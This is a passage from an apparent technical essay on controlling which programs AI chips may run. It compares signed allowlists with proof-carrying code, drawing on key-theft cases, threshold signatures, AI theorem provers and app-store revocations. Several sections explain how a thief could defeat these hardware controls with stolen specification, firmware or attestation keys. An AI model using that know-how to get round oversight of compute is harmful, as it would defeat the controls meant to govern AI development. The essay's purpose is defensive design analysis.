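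The main obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. IFP calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI but gives no figures, and published results for the largest current models are lacking. The best-known measurements are from 2024 and probably overstate the computation needed today. zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed one input correctly. A GPU normally processes such an input in about a second or less. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger than that image model.

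Those systems prove that a computation ran correctly, so the work of proving grows with the computation. A developer needs to prove only once that a program obeys a specification, however long the program then runs. If the zero-knowledge version of a check were a million times slower than the ordinary one, Necula and Lee's 1.4-millisecond check would take about 23 minutes. The longest check in the Linux experiment, which took three seconds, would take about 35 days. A company might accept either delay before a training run that lasts months, but not each time it corrects a line of code.

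## Stolen signing keys and recovery from theft

A private signing key is a number that someone can copy without affecting the original. In one common scheme it is 256 bits long, short enough to write on a slip of paper. Under a signed allowlist, a thief with the key can approve any program, and every chip that checks signatures against the matching public key will run it. The thief doesn't need to break into the chips, and nobody can detect the forgery by examining the signature, because it is mathematically as valid as the authority's own.

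A proof requirement has no secret like a signing key that an attacker could steal to approve programs, because a sound checker accepts no proof for a program that breaks the specification. An attacker who knew the checker's source code, the circuit layout and every proof users have submitted still could not prove that the fast loop from earlier stays inside a ten-cell buffer.

### Five cases of exposed keys

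Sony's PlayStation 3, on sale from November 2006, was meant to run only software that Sony had signed. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony's signing software reused a number that should have been random each time, so anyone could calculate private keys from published signatures. The mistake had gone publicly unreported for about four years. Sony issued firmware with new keys and changed the hardware in later models, but it could not replace the lowest levels of the start-up chain in consoles already sold. Owners who wanted to run their own software could decline the updates, but they would lose access to Sony's online service.

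The extortion group Lapsus$ stole two code-signing certificates and their private keys when it broke into Nvidia's network in February 2022. The certificates were for Windows software, not for the firmware on Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia discovered the intrusion that month, and malware signed with the stolen certificates was circulating by early March. Both certificates had already expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, under an exception that keeps old hardware working. Microsoft could block particular malicious files, but rejecting everything signed with the two certificates would also have disabled genuine Nvidia drivers.

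The next case involved Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware a PC loads. The PC's maker holds the private key and fuses a hash of the matching public key into the machine. In April 2023, attackers stole about 1.5 terabytes of data from the manufacturer MSI and released it. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, counted four Boot Guard keys in the release, affecting 116 MSI devices, and 27 other firmware-signing keys. MSI disclosed the attack the same month, but the early warning helped little because a fused hash is hard to change. Firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys was still coming out in 2025.

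In the fourth case, many PC makers shipped products that trusted a key meant only for testing. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to much of the industry, had generated a test version of the Platform Key, the master key for Secure Boot on PCs, and labelled it "DO NOT TRUST". The security firm Binarly, which named the problem PKfail, found untrusted Platform Keys of this kind in more than 10% of the firmware it scanned, with release dates from May 2012 to June 2024. The private half of one key leaked in late 2022 according to TechSpot, or in 2023 according to Matrosov and Pagani. Binarly warned of the problem in July 2024.

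PC owners could recover from PKfail because the Platform Key is stored in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, directs owners to firmware updates and to a tool that replaces the test key. Matrosov and Pagani later found no affected devices among those released in early 2025.

In the most recent major case, an attacker could have worked out the signing keys without stealing them. eMudhra, an Indian company, signs certificates that websites and software publishers use to prove their identity. On 30 April 2025, a script it had written to move new keys between devices cut eight of them down to a single byte, which has only 256 possible values. Reporters at The Hacker News worked out all eight, which ranged from 4 to 237, from the public certificates (*eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise*, 2026). Two rounds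 of audits missed the fault, and a researcher reported it on 17 October 2026, nearly 18 months after the script ran.

Chrome took 100 minutes from receiving the report to block the six certificates used for websites, and Firefox took just under three hours, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). Other software will take longer. The Go programming language received a fix on 20 October, but existing Go programs will not reject the bad keys until developers rebuild those programs, according to The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026). The recovery also disrupted legitimate websites. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the official record of the incident, links to complaints that two Indian government websites no longer loaded.

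MSI was in a worse position than the makers affected by PKfail, mainly because neither attackers nor the manufacturer can change fuses, whereas the manufacturer can update rewritable memory. Recovery also depended on whether users wanted the fix. PC and browser users did, but some PlayStation owners welcomed the leak. A company that wanted to train a forbidden model would also welcome a leak, and would refuse any update that made its chips reject the stolen key. An allowlist for AI chips would therefore depend on the expiring approvals and revocation lists described earlier, which stop a chip from working if its owner avoids updates. The authority would have to sign those lists with a separate key so that the thief couldn't issue new ones.

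### The Secure Boot certificates that expired in 2026

Replacing a widely trusted key is slow even when nobody has stolen it. Most Windows PCs made before 2024 rely on Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 and that expired between June and October 2026. Microsoft created replacements in 2023. It had to send them out through Windows updates, PC makers had to authorise the change with their own Platform Keys, and some owners had to update their firmware first. Companies had to test the change on each model they used, because a mistake in start-up software can stop a machine from starting.

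A PC that missed the deadline still starts, because its firmware generally doesn't enforce the expiry dates. But it can no longer receive some fixes to its start-up software or new lists of dangerous programs to block. Machines that their makers no longer support may never get the new certificates. There appears to be no published total cost, though the work took Microsoft, the PC makers and corporate IT departments about three years.

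AI chips should be easier to update, because far fewer companies make them and most powerful chips are in professionally run data centres. In a planned key replacement, the old key can sign the message introducing the new one. That isn't safe after a theft, because the thief can sign such a message too and install their own key. The authority therefore needs a reserve key, kept offline, with its public half already in every chip.

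### Guarding the key and exposing its misuse

The usual protection against key theft is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs files without releasing the key. An intruder in the authority's network may be able to request signatures during the intrusion, but cannot copy the key and keep using it after losing access.

An HSM protects keys only if the procedures around it are sound. eMudhra said its modules worked correctly, but its script read the private keys out into an ordinary computer's memory. In November 2026, eMudhra revoked eight more certificates whose keys the script had not shortened, because the company could not show that it had handled those keys properly.

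An attacker may also get what they want without stealing the key. Cryptocurrency exchanges offer some of the best evidence about determined attackers because they use signing keys to guard billions of dollars. Binance estimates that it lost about $6.3 billion in October 2026. According to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026), Binance's early investigation suggests that the attacker used an engineer's laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals, and found no evidence that private keys had leaked.

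Attackers can also get signing certificates by breaking into the companies that issue them. The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, attackers tricked DigiCert support staff into opening a malicious file, used the staff's access to obtain code-signing certificates meant for customers, and signed malware with them. The trusted publisher model for AI chips would be open to a similar attack, since an intruder could try to get their own key certified under a real company's name.

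Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. The authority keeps a root key offline and uses it to certify a new working key each month, which chips accept only for that month. Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, changed its key every three days. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that an attacker nevertheless emptied the service with a transaction signed by the current key. Three days is enough time to move money but far too little to train a frontier model. Short-lived keys should therefore work better for AI chips than they did for Chainflip, provided that the chips repeat their checks during a run.

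The authority can also publish every approval in a log that anyone can add to but nobody can secretly delete from. The log's operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single top hash covers the whole log. The operator can prove that a log of a million approvals contains a particular one by sending 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The chip uses them to recompute the top hash and compares the result with a copy the operator has signed. If the chip rejects unlogged approvals, a thief must either publish the forgery or steal the operator's key as well.

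Chrome and some other browsers accept a website certificate only if a public log of this kind includes it, so in the eMudhra case Google could quickly establish that nobody had used the weak keys to deceive those browsers' users. But Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes* points out that a forged certificate used against software that ignores the logs would leave no public record. A log also reveals a forgery only after the thief has made it, and only if somebody checks the log. For an AI chip, the authority could compare the log with its own list of approvals every hour and revoke anything it didn't recognise.

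None of these measures helps if an attacker can calculate the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do this for RSA and the common elliptic-curve schemes, although nobody is known to have built one. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published standards for signatures designed to resist such machines. These signatures take up at least 2,420 bytes under the ML-DSA standard, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve scheme. The extra size matters little for a chip that loads programs of many megabytes.

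Changing the signature scheme is harder after manufacture, so a designer has to plan for it in advance. In a talk called *flexHEG*, the researcher known as Davidad recommended building a post-quantum accelerator into the security hardware because the chip might need it during its lifetime. An ordinary proof doesn't rely on these cryptographic assumptions, but the signature on the proof checker's firmware does.

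### Requiring k of n keys

A threshold signature removes the single secret by dividing the power to sign among n holders, any k of whom can produce a valid signature together. The toy RSA key from earlier shows the principle for two holders who must both take part. Its private exponent was 7, and the signature on the hash 4 was 16. Split the exponent into 3 and 4:

1. The first holder computes 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder on division by 33, which is 31.
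2. The second holder computes 4⁴ = 256 and keeps the remainder, which is 25.
3. Anyone can multiply the two results to get 775, which leaves the remainder 16.

The result is the same signature as before, but neither holder has seen the exponent 7. Schemes that let any k of n holders sign divide the key in a more complicated way. In many of them, the chip's check doesn't change, because the finished signature has the same form as one made by a single holder.

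Forging an approval now takes k thefts, while n − k + 1 refusals block one, because they leave fewer than k holders willing to sign. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft over some period and the thefts are independent. For a 3-of-5 scheme, the chance that thieves get at least three keys is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds. Its last column is based on each holder also having an independent 5% chance of refusing to sign or losing their key.

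| Holders required | Thefts needed to forge an approval | Chance of forgery | Refusals needed to block one | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 22.6% |

A threshold that is very safe against theft therefore makes it easy to stop all approvals, by accident or on purpose. An extreme case is the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which puts thousands of small locks in each AI chip. The locks stop the chip from working unless its owner keeps obtaining licences, which depend on a signing key as an allowlist does. A thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. An attacker who destroyed every copy could disable the chips for good, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places,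 although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

The 0.12% figure is probably much too low for real keys, because thefts are rarely independent. The holders may use the same model of HSM, the same software or the same cloud provider. A 1% chance that a shared fault exposes every key at once would raise the risk for a 3-of-5 scheme to about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. eMudhra's script was one such fault and ruined eight keys in one day.

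Cryptocurrency thefts provide more examples. Ronin, a blockchain for an online game, required five of nine keys, but a single company held four and had temporary authority to use a fifth, which nobody had revoked. In March 2022, attackers stole almost $620 million, and nobody noticed for six days. Bybit, an exchange, required several people to approve transfers from the wallet that was robbed in February 2025. Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack* traces the theft of about $1.5 billion to tampering with the wallet software. The signers still had their keys, but they all relied on the same software to show them what they were signing. Chainflip required 100 of 150 holders to sign. White notes that Chainflip claims to have found how its key was exposed but has not published an explanation.

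An authority can make key thefts more independent of one another by choosing holders in different countries who use different hardware and software. Each holder should also compute the program's hash on their own equipment rather than trust a shared screen. Giving each holder independent reviewers would be better still, but it would multiply the review work for every approval.

Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. This limits the damage from one theft but gives thieves more targets. With 20 batches and the same 5% risk for each key, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, though each stolen key would open only a twentieth of the chips if the batches are equal in size. PC makers already differ in how many keys they use. Between 2021 and 2024, Matrosov and Pagani found 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and only six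 in Acer's. They note that fewer keys are easier to secure, but that losing one affects many more devices.

### Keys that a proof requirement still needs

A proof requirement removes the key that approves programs. Most designs would keep three other kinds of key:

- A key for signing new versions of the specification.
- A key for signing updates to the proof checker's firmware.
- A private key in each chip for attestation, with which it reports to outsiders what it is running.

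A stolen specification key can undo the whole advantage of requiring proofs. Suppose the specification lets a program write only to cells 0 to 99. The thief signs a new version that lets programs write to any cell. Every program satisfies this rule, so the proof takes one line and the checker is correct to accept it. The thief can then run any program on every chip that accepts the update, just as if they had stolen an allowlist's signing key. A thief with the firmware key can do the same by installing a checker that accepts everything. Allowlist chips have a firmware key too, so this danger is no reason to prefer either condition.

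A stolen attestation key does less damage. A thief could use it to make false reports in one chip's name, for example by telling a regulator that the chip is enforcing the specification while a different chip, with no checker, does the work. The key doesn't let the thief make an intact chip accept a bad proof. The manufacturer's key for certifying attestation keys is more valuable, because a thief could use it to certify keys for any number of chips that don't exist. If the chips in a cluster connect only to chips with valid certificates, a forged certificate could also connect an unrestricted chip to restricted ones.

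A specification key should still be easier to protect than an allowlist key, because its holders use it less often. An authority that approves 1,000 programs a week signs 52,000 times a year, probably through an automated system that an intruder could misuse. A specification might change twice a year, so its key could stay in a safe the rest of the time. Signing could also require many of the key's holders, since a week's delay in assembling them would matter little.

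This advantage depends on changing the rules rarely. Davidad wants a FlexHEG to accept new rules perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. The signing system would then have to be online almost constantly, as it would for an allowlist. He also proposes that some updates should permanently limit which rules later updates can impose. If the hardware enforced those limits, they would also bind someone who stole the signing key.

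Designers can avoid needing a specification key by fixing the specification in read-only memory. They would have to put the checker there too, or a thief with the firmware key could replace it. Nobody could then use a stolen key to make an intact chip run a program that violates the specification. But nobody could fix gaps in the specification or bugs in the checker either, so these would last as long as the chips. With an allowlist, by contrast, the authority can stop approving a dangerous kind of program once it learns of the danger, even if the allowlist key is fixed in hardware.

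A compromise would let the specification become stricter but never looser. The chip would accept a new version only with a proof that every program satisfying the new version also satisfies the old one. A thief with the update key could not admit any program that the old specification excluded. They could, however, impose a specification that no program satisfies, and the chips would refuse all work from then on.

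## New and changing programs under each condition

AI researchers change their code every day, so a chip that checks programs will constantly receive new ones. Each new program has to wait for a review under a signed allowlist. A proof requirement avoids that wait, but somebody has to find a proof, and some safe programs never get one. These problems arise even when nobody wants to block the program.

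### Waiting for a signature

Apple's App Store is probably the largest scheme in which a company reviews and signs other people's software. Apple says that, on average, it reviews 90% of submissions within 24 hours. In 2024 it reviewed about 7.8 million submissions and rejected about 1.9 million. Apple has said its review team has more than 500 people. With the work split equally among 500 people, each would review about 300 submissions a week, or one every eight minutes of a 40-hour week. Software does some of the checking, but eight minutes is far too short to find a subtle fault in a training program.

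Deeper reviews take much longer. The US and Canadian governments jointly validate cryptographic products, and companies have often waited more than a year for a certificate. A queue can also build up quickly. Suppose an authority can review 100 programs a day and receives 110. The queue grows by ten a day, so after three months it contains about 900 programs, and a new one waits nine days.

Even a one-day wait would be expensive during a large training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper on its language models, describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times, and software bugs caused 54 of these interruptions, or about one a day. Some probably needed only a restart, but if a fix changed the signed code, the chips would sit idle until the authority approved it. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, each day of waiting would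 cost nearly $800,000.

The authority could let the company sign its own fixes, as in the trusted publisher model, or promise to review urgent fixes within an hour. Both options shorten the wait by giving up some of the review.

### Signed firmware and the Nouveau driver

Nouveau is an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia's graphics cards. Its developers wrote it largely by studying how the hardware behaves, since Nvidia published little documentation. Starting with its second-generation Maxwell cards in 2014, Nvidia made parts of each chip accept only firmware it had signed. One of these parts controls the card's power and clock speed. Nouveau's developers could write firmware for this part, but the chip would not run it.

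Nvidia later released signed firmware that let Nouveau produce 3D graphics on these cards, but not the firmware needed to raise the clock speed of desktop models. The desktop cards therefore stayed at their low startup clock speed, and many games ran at a fraction of the speed they reached with Nvidia's driver.

Newer cards, from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards, have a separate management processor, and Nvidia lets Linux distributors supply the processor's signed firmware. Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, allowed Nouveau to use this firmware and run the cards at full speed. Developers are also writing Nova, a successor to Nouveau, for the same cards. Desktop cards from the second Maxwell generation and the later Pascal generation still appear to lack the firmware they need, and Nvidia has ended regular updates to its own driver for them.

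Nvidia required signatures only for firmware, so anyone could still write ordinary programs for these cards. A signed allowlist would require signatures for those programs too. Under a proof requirement, Nouveau's developers might have been able to install their own firmware by proving, for example, that it kept the voltage within safe limits. But they would have needed an accurate formal model of the hardware, which only Nvidia could have written.

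### What the seL4 proof cost

The best-known operating system proof is for seL4, a microkernel, which is a small core that controls what other programs can do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, reports that it had 8,700 lines of C and that the proof covered 7,500 of them, leaving out the boot code. The proof was 200,000 lines long, nearly 27 for each line of code it covered. Designing, documenting, writing and verifying the system took about 25 person-years. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 of these went into the proof.

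At that rate, a million lines of code would take roughly 2,700 person-years. This is a poor forecast for an AI chip, because the seL4 team also had to invent new tools and methods, and because they proved that the code always does what its specification describes, which is much harder than proving that it stays within its memory. Still, effort on this scale is why Yang worried in 2012 that only well-funded companies could afford proofs, though he added that there was no data on the question.

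### AI systems that write proofs

AI systems can write many of these proofs, but they have been better at mathematics than at software. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that leading systems prove more than 90% of the olympiad-level problems in miniF2F, a standard mathematical test. On vericoding, a set of more than 12,000 programming tasks, the reported success rate in Lean was 27% when the set came out.

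Newer systems do better at both. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, gave one AI prover both university competition problems and statements about short programs. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write whole collections of code and prove that the code met given specifications. Two other groups tested AI systems on theorems that people had already stated. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory, and Zhang and colleagues used seL4.

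| Source | Task | Proved | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues | Competition mathematics (PutnamBench) | 669 of 672 problems | October 2026 |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Statements about short programs (AEGIS) | 1,054 of 2,000 statements | October 2026 |
| Ye and colleagues | Code and proofs for whole repositories (Vero) | 27 of 43 repositories in full | August 2026 |
| Kan and colleagues | Core of the Iris library | 4,257 of 4,257 lemmas | July 2026 |
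| Zhang and colleagues | Important theorems about seL4 | 341 of 660 theorems | February 2026 |

The top two rows come from the same prover, so they give the clearest comparison between mathematics and code. The programs were short solutions to LeetCode interview-practice problems. Even these require proofs of facts that a mathematician could ignore, such as that a sum fits in 32 bits. The prover had 30 minutes for each statement. The 946 statements it did not prove are probably not all failures of the prover, because the generator was also asked for properties that should be false.

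The seL4 result is the closest to production code, and it probably understates what current AI can do. The model had seven billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines and keep its code private. The best earlier result was 27%, from GPT-4 on a different set of seL4 theorems.

A much larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, achieved the perfect score on Iris. Its proofs took just over five minutes on average, although the hardest took 4.7 hours. The same system proved all 217 lemmas it attempted about Rust's standard libraries, including the locks that stop threads from interfering with one another. The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training, but Kan and colleagues report that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. The system also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean.

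In both projects, however, experts had already decided which theorems to prove and broken the work into manageable pieces. A company with a new training program would have to do this itself or find an AI system that could. The Vero results suggest that this is still difficult. Ten of the 43 repositories were not solved by any system tested, and the agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building lemmas they could reuse.

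Changing one part of a program can also break proofs in another. Ye and colleagues found that this often happened when agents rewrote code in harder repositories. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) made changes easier to verify by modelling only the new code. They built formal versions of 500 real software fixes and used assumptions to describe the unchanged functions that each fix called. They tested these assumptions but did not prove them. A chip that accepts programs from anyone could not rely on such assumptions, because an attacker could hide a fault in an unproved function. The company would need a proof for the unchanged functions too, though it could reuse that proof until those functions changed.

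The same study found that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 95% of the issues when given a correct formal specification, up from 85% without one. When the model had to write the specification itself, only 56% of its attempts passed an audit, usually because they left part of the required behaviour unconstrained. Such mistakes matter less for a chip that comes with a published specification. An AI might still choose a bad intermediate lemma, but the proof would fail and the chip would not run the program. The people who write the chip's specification could make the same kind of mistake, with much worse results.

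Suppose a change to a training program requires 100 new lemmas as hard as those in Iris. At just over five minutes each, proving them one after another would take about nine hours. A company could shorten this by running many copies of the prover at once, but it couldn't shorten an authority's queue for signatures that way. No published result covers a complete training system on GPUs, so the number of lemmas is a guess, and some may be beyond any current prover.

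### Safe programs that Linux refuses

Linux's eBPF verifier provides the best evidence of what happens when an automatic check refuses safe code. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 72 changes that developers made to get their programs past the verifier in three popular eBPF projects. The original program was safe in every case.

Most often, in 27 cases, developers had to split or simplify a program because it exceeded the verifier's complexity limits. BMC, which speeds up a widely used caching system, is an example from outside the 72. It needed only two eBPF programs in principle, but its developers had to divide it into seven and limit how much data it could handle. In 22 other cases, developers changed their source code to make the compiler produce instructions that the verifier would accept. In 15, they rearranged the code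 or supplied extra information to help the verifier track a value.

A verifier can reject even a trivial program whose source code is correct. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example that reads a number, adds one and returns the last bit of the result. The verifier rejects this program if it is compiled without optimisation. The error message identifies the instruction where the verifier stopped, which may come well after the one that caused the problem.

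A longer example in *Keel*, by Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), shows how a proof can help. A program stores two records in an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and may take up to 800 − u bytes, so it ends no later than:

u + (800 − u) = 800

The program is therefore safe. But the verifier records a separate range for each value and does not track how the two are related. It calculates that the second record starts between 0 and 800 and is up to 800 bytes long, so the record could end at byte 1,600. The verifier therefore rejects the program. A proof that the two values of u cancel out takes 33 steps and 852 bytes.

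Sun's proposal would let the verifier accept such a proof, although 109 of the 512 rejected programs in his experiment still failed. A solver with more than 500,000 lines of code looks for the proofs, and a checker of about 5,000 lines checks them. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker, some of which let an attacker get a forged proof accepted. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct. The replacement loaded the same real programs as the original and rejected the forged proofs.

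Necula and Lee noted that a developer who can't complete a proof can often add tests to the program. Tests don't help if the specification forbids something the program has to do, or if the developer can't work out which fact the proof is missing. Small teams will probably give up sooner than large companies, as Yang feared.

### Kernels written while a job is running

AI software often generates new code after a job has started. PyTorch, a widely used library for AI research, has included a compiler that does this since 2023. If the first batch of data contains texts of 1,000 words, the compiler may write a GPU kernel with the number 1,000 built in. If a later batch contains texts of a different length, the compiler may have to write another. It can also produce several versions of a kernel, time them on the chip and keep the fastest. Nobody knows in advance which version will be fastest.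 The graphics driver may then translate that version into the chip's own instructions.

Approval by exact hash becomes unworkable when a compiler can produce many versions of the same routine. Suppose a routine might handle 50 text lengths and eight batch sizes, and the compiler can divide the work among the GPU's threads in ten ways. That makes 50 × 8 × 10 = 4,000 possible kernels, each with its own hash. The authority would have to sign them all beforehand, and a compiler update could change every one. The job would stop at any kernel missing from the list.

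A signed template with blanks for the three settings could cover all 4,000. This works for routines the authority has already seen, but a researcher who invents a new operation still has to apply for a new template.

Signing the compiler is more flexible. The compiler would run in a protected part of the computer and sign each kernel it produced, and the chip would accept that signature. Like a signed interpreter, a signed compiler in effect approves everything it is given, so signing it is useful only if it enforces some rule, for example by adding a bounds test before every write. Jia and colleagues' system, Rex, relies on a compiler in a similar way. Developers write Linux extensions in the safe part of the Rust language, and Linux does not verify them again when it loads them. A signed compiler becomes part of the trusted computing base, and a bug in it could put a valid signature on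 an unsafe kernel.

A compiler that emits proofs avoids this. It chose the loop limits and the size of each buffer, so it has most of the facts a proof needs. Because the chip checks the proof, it doesn't have to trust the compiler, and it rejects the faulty kernel if the compiler has a bug. Yang hoped for languages of this kind, and researchers have since built some for eBPF. *VEP* (2025) describes a compiler that carries a programmer's notes about why the code is safe into the compiled program, where a small checker can use them. Cai and colleagues describe another project, Proof-Carrying BPF, whose compiler predicts where the Linux verifier will get stuck and puts the necessary proofs in the program file.

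Generating the proof along with the code could save a lot of time, because checking a finished proof is much faster than verifying a finished kernel. At ProofWright's average speed, verifying 4,000 finished kernels would take 200 hours on one machine. Necula and Lee's checker took 3.6 milliseconds for a short loop, and at that speed 4,000 checks would take about 14 seconds. Checks for real GPU kernels would take longer, because those kernels are longer and run many threads at once. No GPU compiler in common use appears to emit such proofs yet.

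### Training a model that nobody has proved safe

A model's weights change at every training step, so a run of 100,000 steps produces 100,000 versions of the model, each with its own hash. Nobody can inspect a version before the run produces it.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro want neural networks to do the learning and GPUs to run only programs that come with proofs. These two parts of the plan seem to conflict. Training a network means running it at every step to see what it gets wrong, and nobody has proved what an unfinished network will do, so a GPU that followed the rule could apparently never train one.

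Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the specification describes. It could describe the training program T:

For all starting weights w and all data d, T writes only to its own memory, sends data only to the owner's storage server, and stops within N steps.

The weights are numbers that T reads, multiplies and writes back. A proof can cover every value they might take, as the earlier proof about a loop covered every permitted n. The company can complete the proof before training starts, and it holds at every step, whatever the network learns.

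The specification could instead describe the model that T produces:

For all w and d, the model T(w, d) never gives anyone useful help with building a weapon.

This is false for any ordinary training program, because some data would teach the model to do exactly that. The company could try to prove the property for a particular model, but only after training it, and nobody knows how to write such a proof. If a chip required this second specification before running any program, the objection would be correct and training would have to happen elsewhere. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "risk-commensurate" specifications, so a chip used in training could have a rule about containment instead.

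A containment rule is easiest to apply when a model learns by predicting the next word of existing text. The program compares each prediction with the real word, adjusts the weights and discards the prediction. In some later stages of training, the model practises by running code or using websites, so T has to send what the model writes to other computers. A proof can limit which computers receive these messages, but not what the messages do there. The company could build a closed copy of the websites for the model to practise on, but the software that keeps the copy closed would also have to be correct.

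Containment during training also doesn't make the finished model safe to use, because a dangerous model can satisfy the same rules on memory and network access as a harmless one.

Reviewers under a signed allowlist have the same problem, since they have to approve the training program before the model exists. But they can approve a run in stages, perhaps 10,000 steps at a time, and test the model before signing the next one. The chips would be idle during each round of tests, and the tests could miss a dangerous ability. Under a proof requirement alone, test results couldn't justify approving the next stage, because they don't prove how the model will behave on untested inputs.

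## The power to refuse programs and to change the rules

An approving authority can withhold its signature for any reason, such as to protect safety, weaken a competitor, enforce a contract or please a government. The chip can detect only that the signature is missing. Russell wanted proofs partly to do away with restrictive licensing authorities. Nobody signs customers' AI workloads yet, but phone makers already decide which programs run on other people's devices, and they have used that power in ways that are still disputed.

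### Apple's revocations and removals

An iPhone runs only apps signed by Apple or by someone who holds an Apple certificate. Companies can get an enterprise certificate, which lets them sign apps for their own staff without App Store review. In January 2019, TechCrunch reported that Facebook had used its certificate to give members of the public an app that collected data on how they used their phones. Facebook paid these users, some of them teenagers, up to $20 a month.

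Apple revoked the certificate on 30 January. It said Facebook had broken an agreement limiting such apps to internal use, and that Apple had acted to protect users and their data. The revocation also stopped Facebook's other internal apps, including test versions of its products. The next day Apple revoked Google's certificate over a similar app, which Google had already withdrawn. Apple restored both companies' certificates within about a day.

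Apple had a good case, since both companies had released staff-only apps to the public. But it did not need a court order to halt the internal software of two of its largest competitors, and most of the apps it stopped were legitimate. An authority that used the trusted publisher model for AI chips could do the same to an AI company.

The other cases involved governments. During the 2019 protests, people in Hong Kong used a map called HKmap.live to report where police were. Apple first rejected the app, then approved it in early October. A few days later the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, attacked Apple for approving it, and by 10 October Apple had removed it. Apple said Hong Kong's cybercrime police had confirmed that people were using the map to ambush officers and to find victims in areas without police. The developers said there was no evidence of this. Members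 of the US Congress from both parties asked Apple to restore the app, but it did not.

The app ICEBlock let people in the United States report sightings of immigration agents to others nearby. Apple removed it on 2 October 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had demanded the removal and argued that the app put agents at risk. Apple said it had acted on safety information from law enforcement. The developer, Joshua Aaron, considered the app protected speech and sued US officials that December.

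Both times Apple gave safety as its reason and relied on the word of police forces that wanted the app removed. The danger may have been real, but outsiders could not verify it. An authority for AI chips would often be in the same position, because much of the evidence that a program is dangerous would come from governments, and some of it would be secret.

### Removal from a store and refusal by the device

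When Apple removed HKmap.live and ICEBlock, it stopped offering them for download, but people who already had the apps could keep using them. HKmap.live also worked as a website. When Apple revoked the enterprise certificates, the phones blocked apps that their users had already installed.

On an iPhone, the difference is smaller than it sounds because most owners can get apps only from Apple's store. European Union law has made Apple permit other stores there since 2024, but Apple still checks and signs the apps they offer.

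An AI chip with a signed allowlist would itself refuse to run unapproved programs, as the phones did in the Facebook case. The authority could stop a dangerous program on an offline chip only if approvals expired, and it could then also end work already under way by refusing to renew an approval. A phone app's developer can offer a website instead, but a company whose training program is refused would need other chips, and there may not be enough of them to train a frontier model.

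### Google's verification of Android developers

Android has traditionally let owners install apps from any source after a warning. Google is now restricting this on certified devices, meaning those that come with Google's own services. Under the rule in its *Android developer verification timeline*, users can install an app on these devices only if a developer with a verified identity has registered it.

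Google set 30 September 2026 as the start date for Android developer verification in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The first stage covers Google Play and the stores of other phone makers, such as Samsung and Xiaomi, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). The rule will extend to all apps on certified devices worldwide in 2027, according to Google's *Android developer verification*.

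Google (2026) says that phone owners can still install unregistered apps with Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers, or through an "advanced flow" intended for experienced users. It also says that Play developers have already registered more than 99% of their apps, so most people should notice little change.

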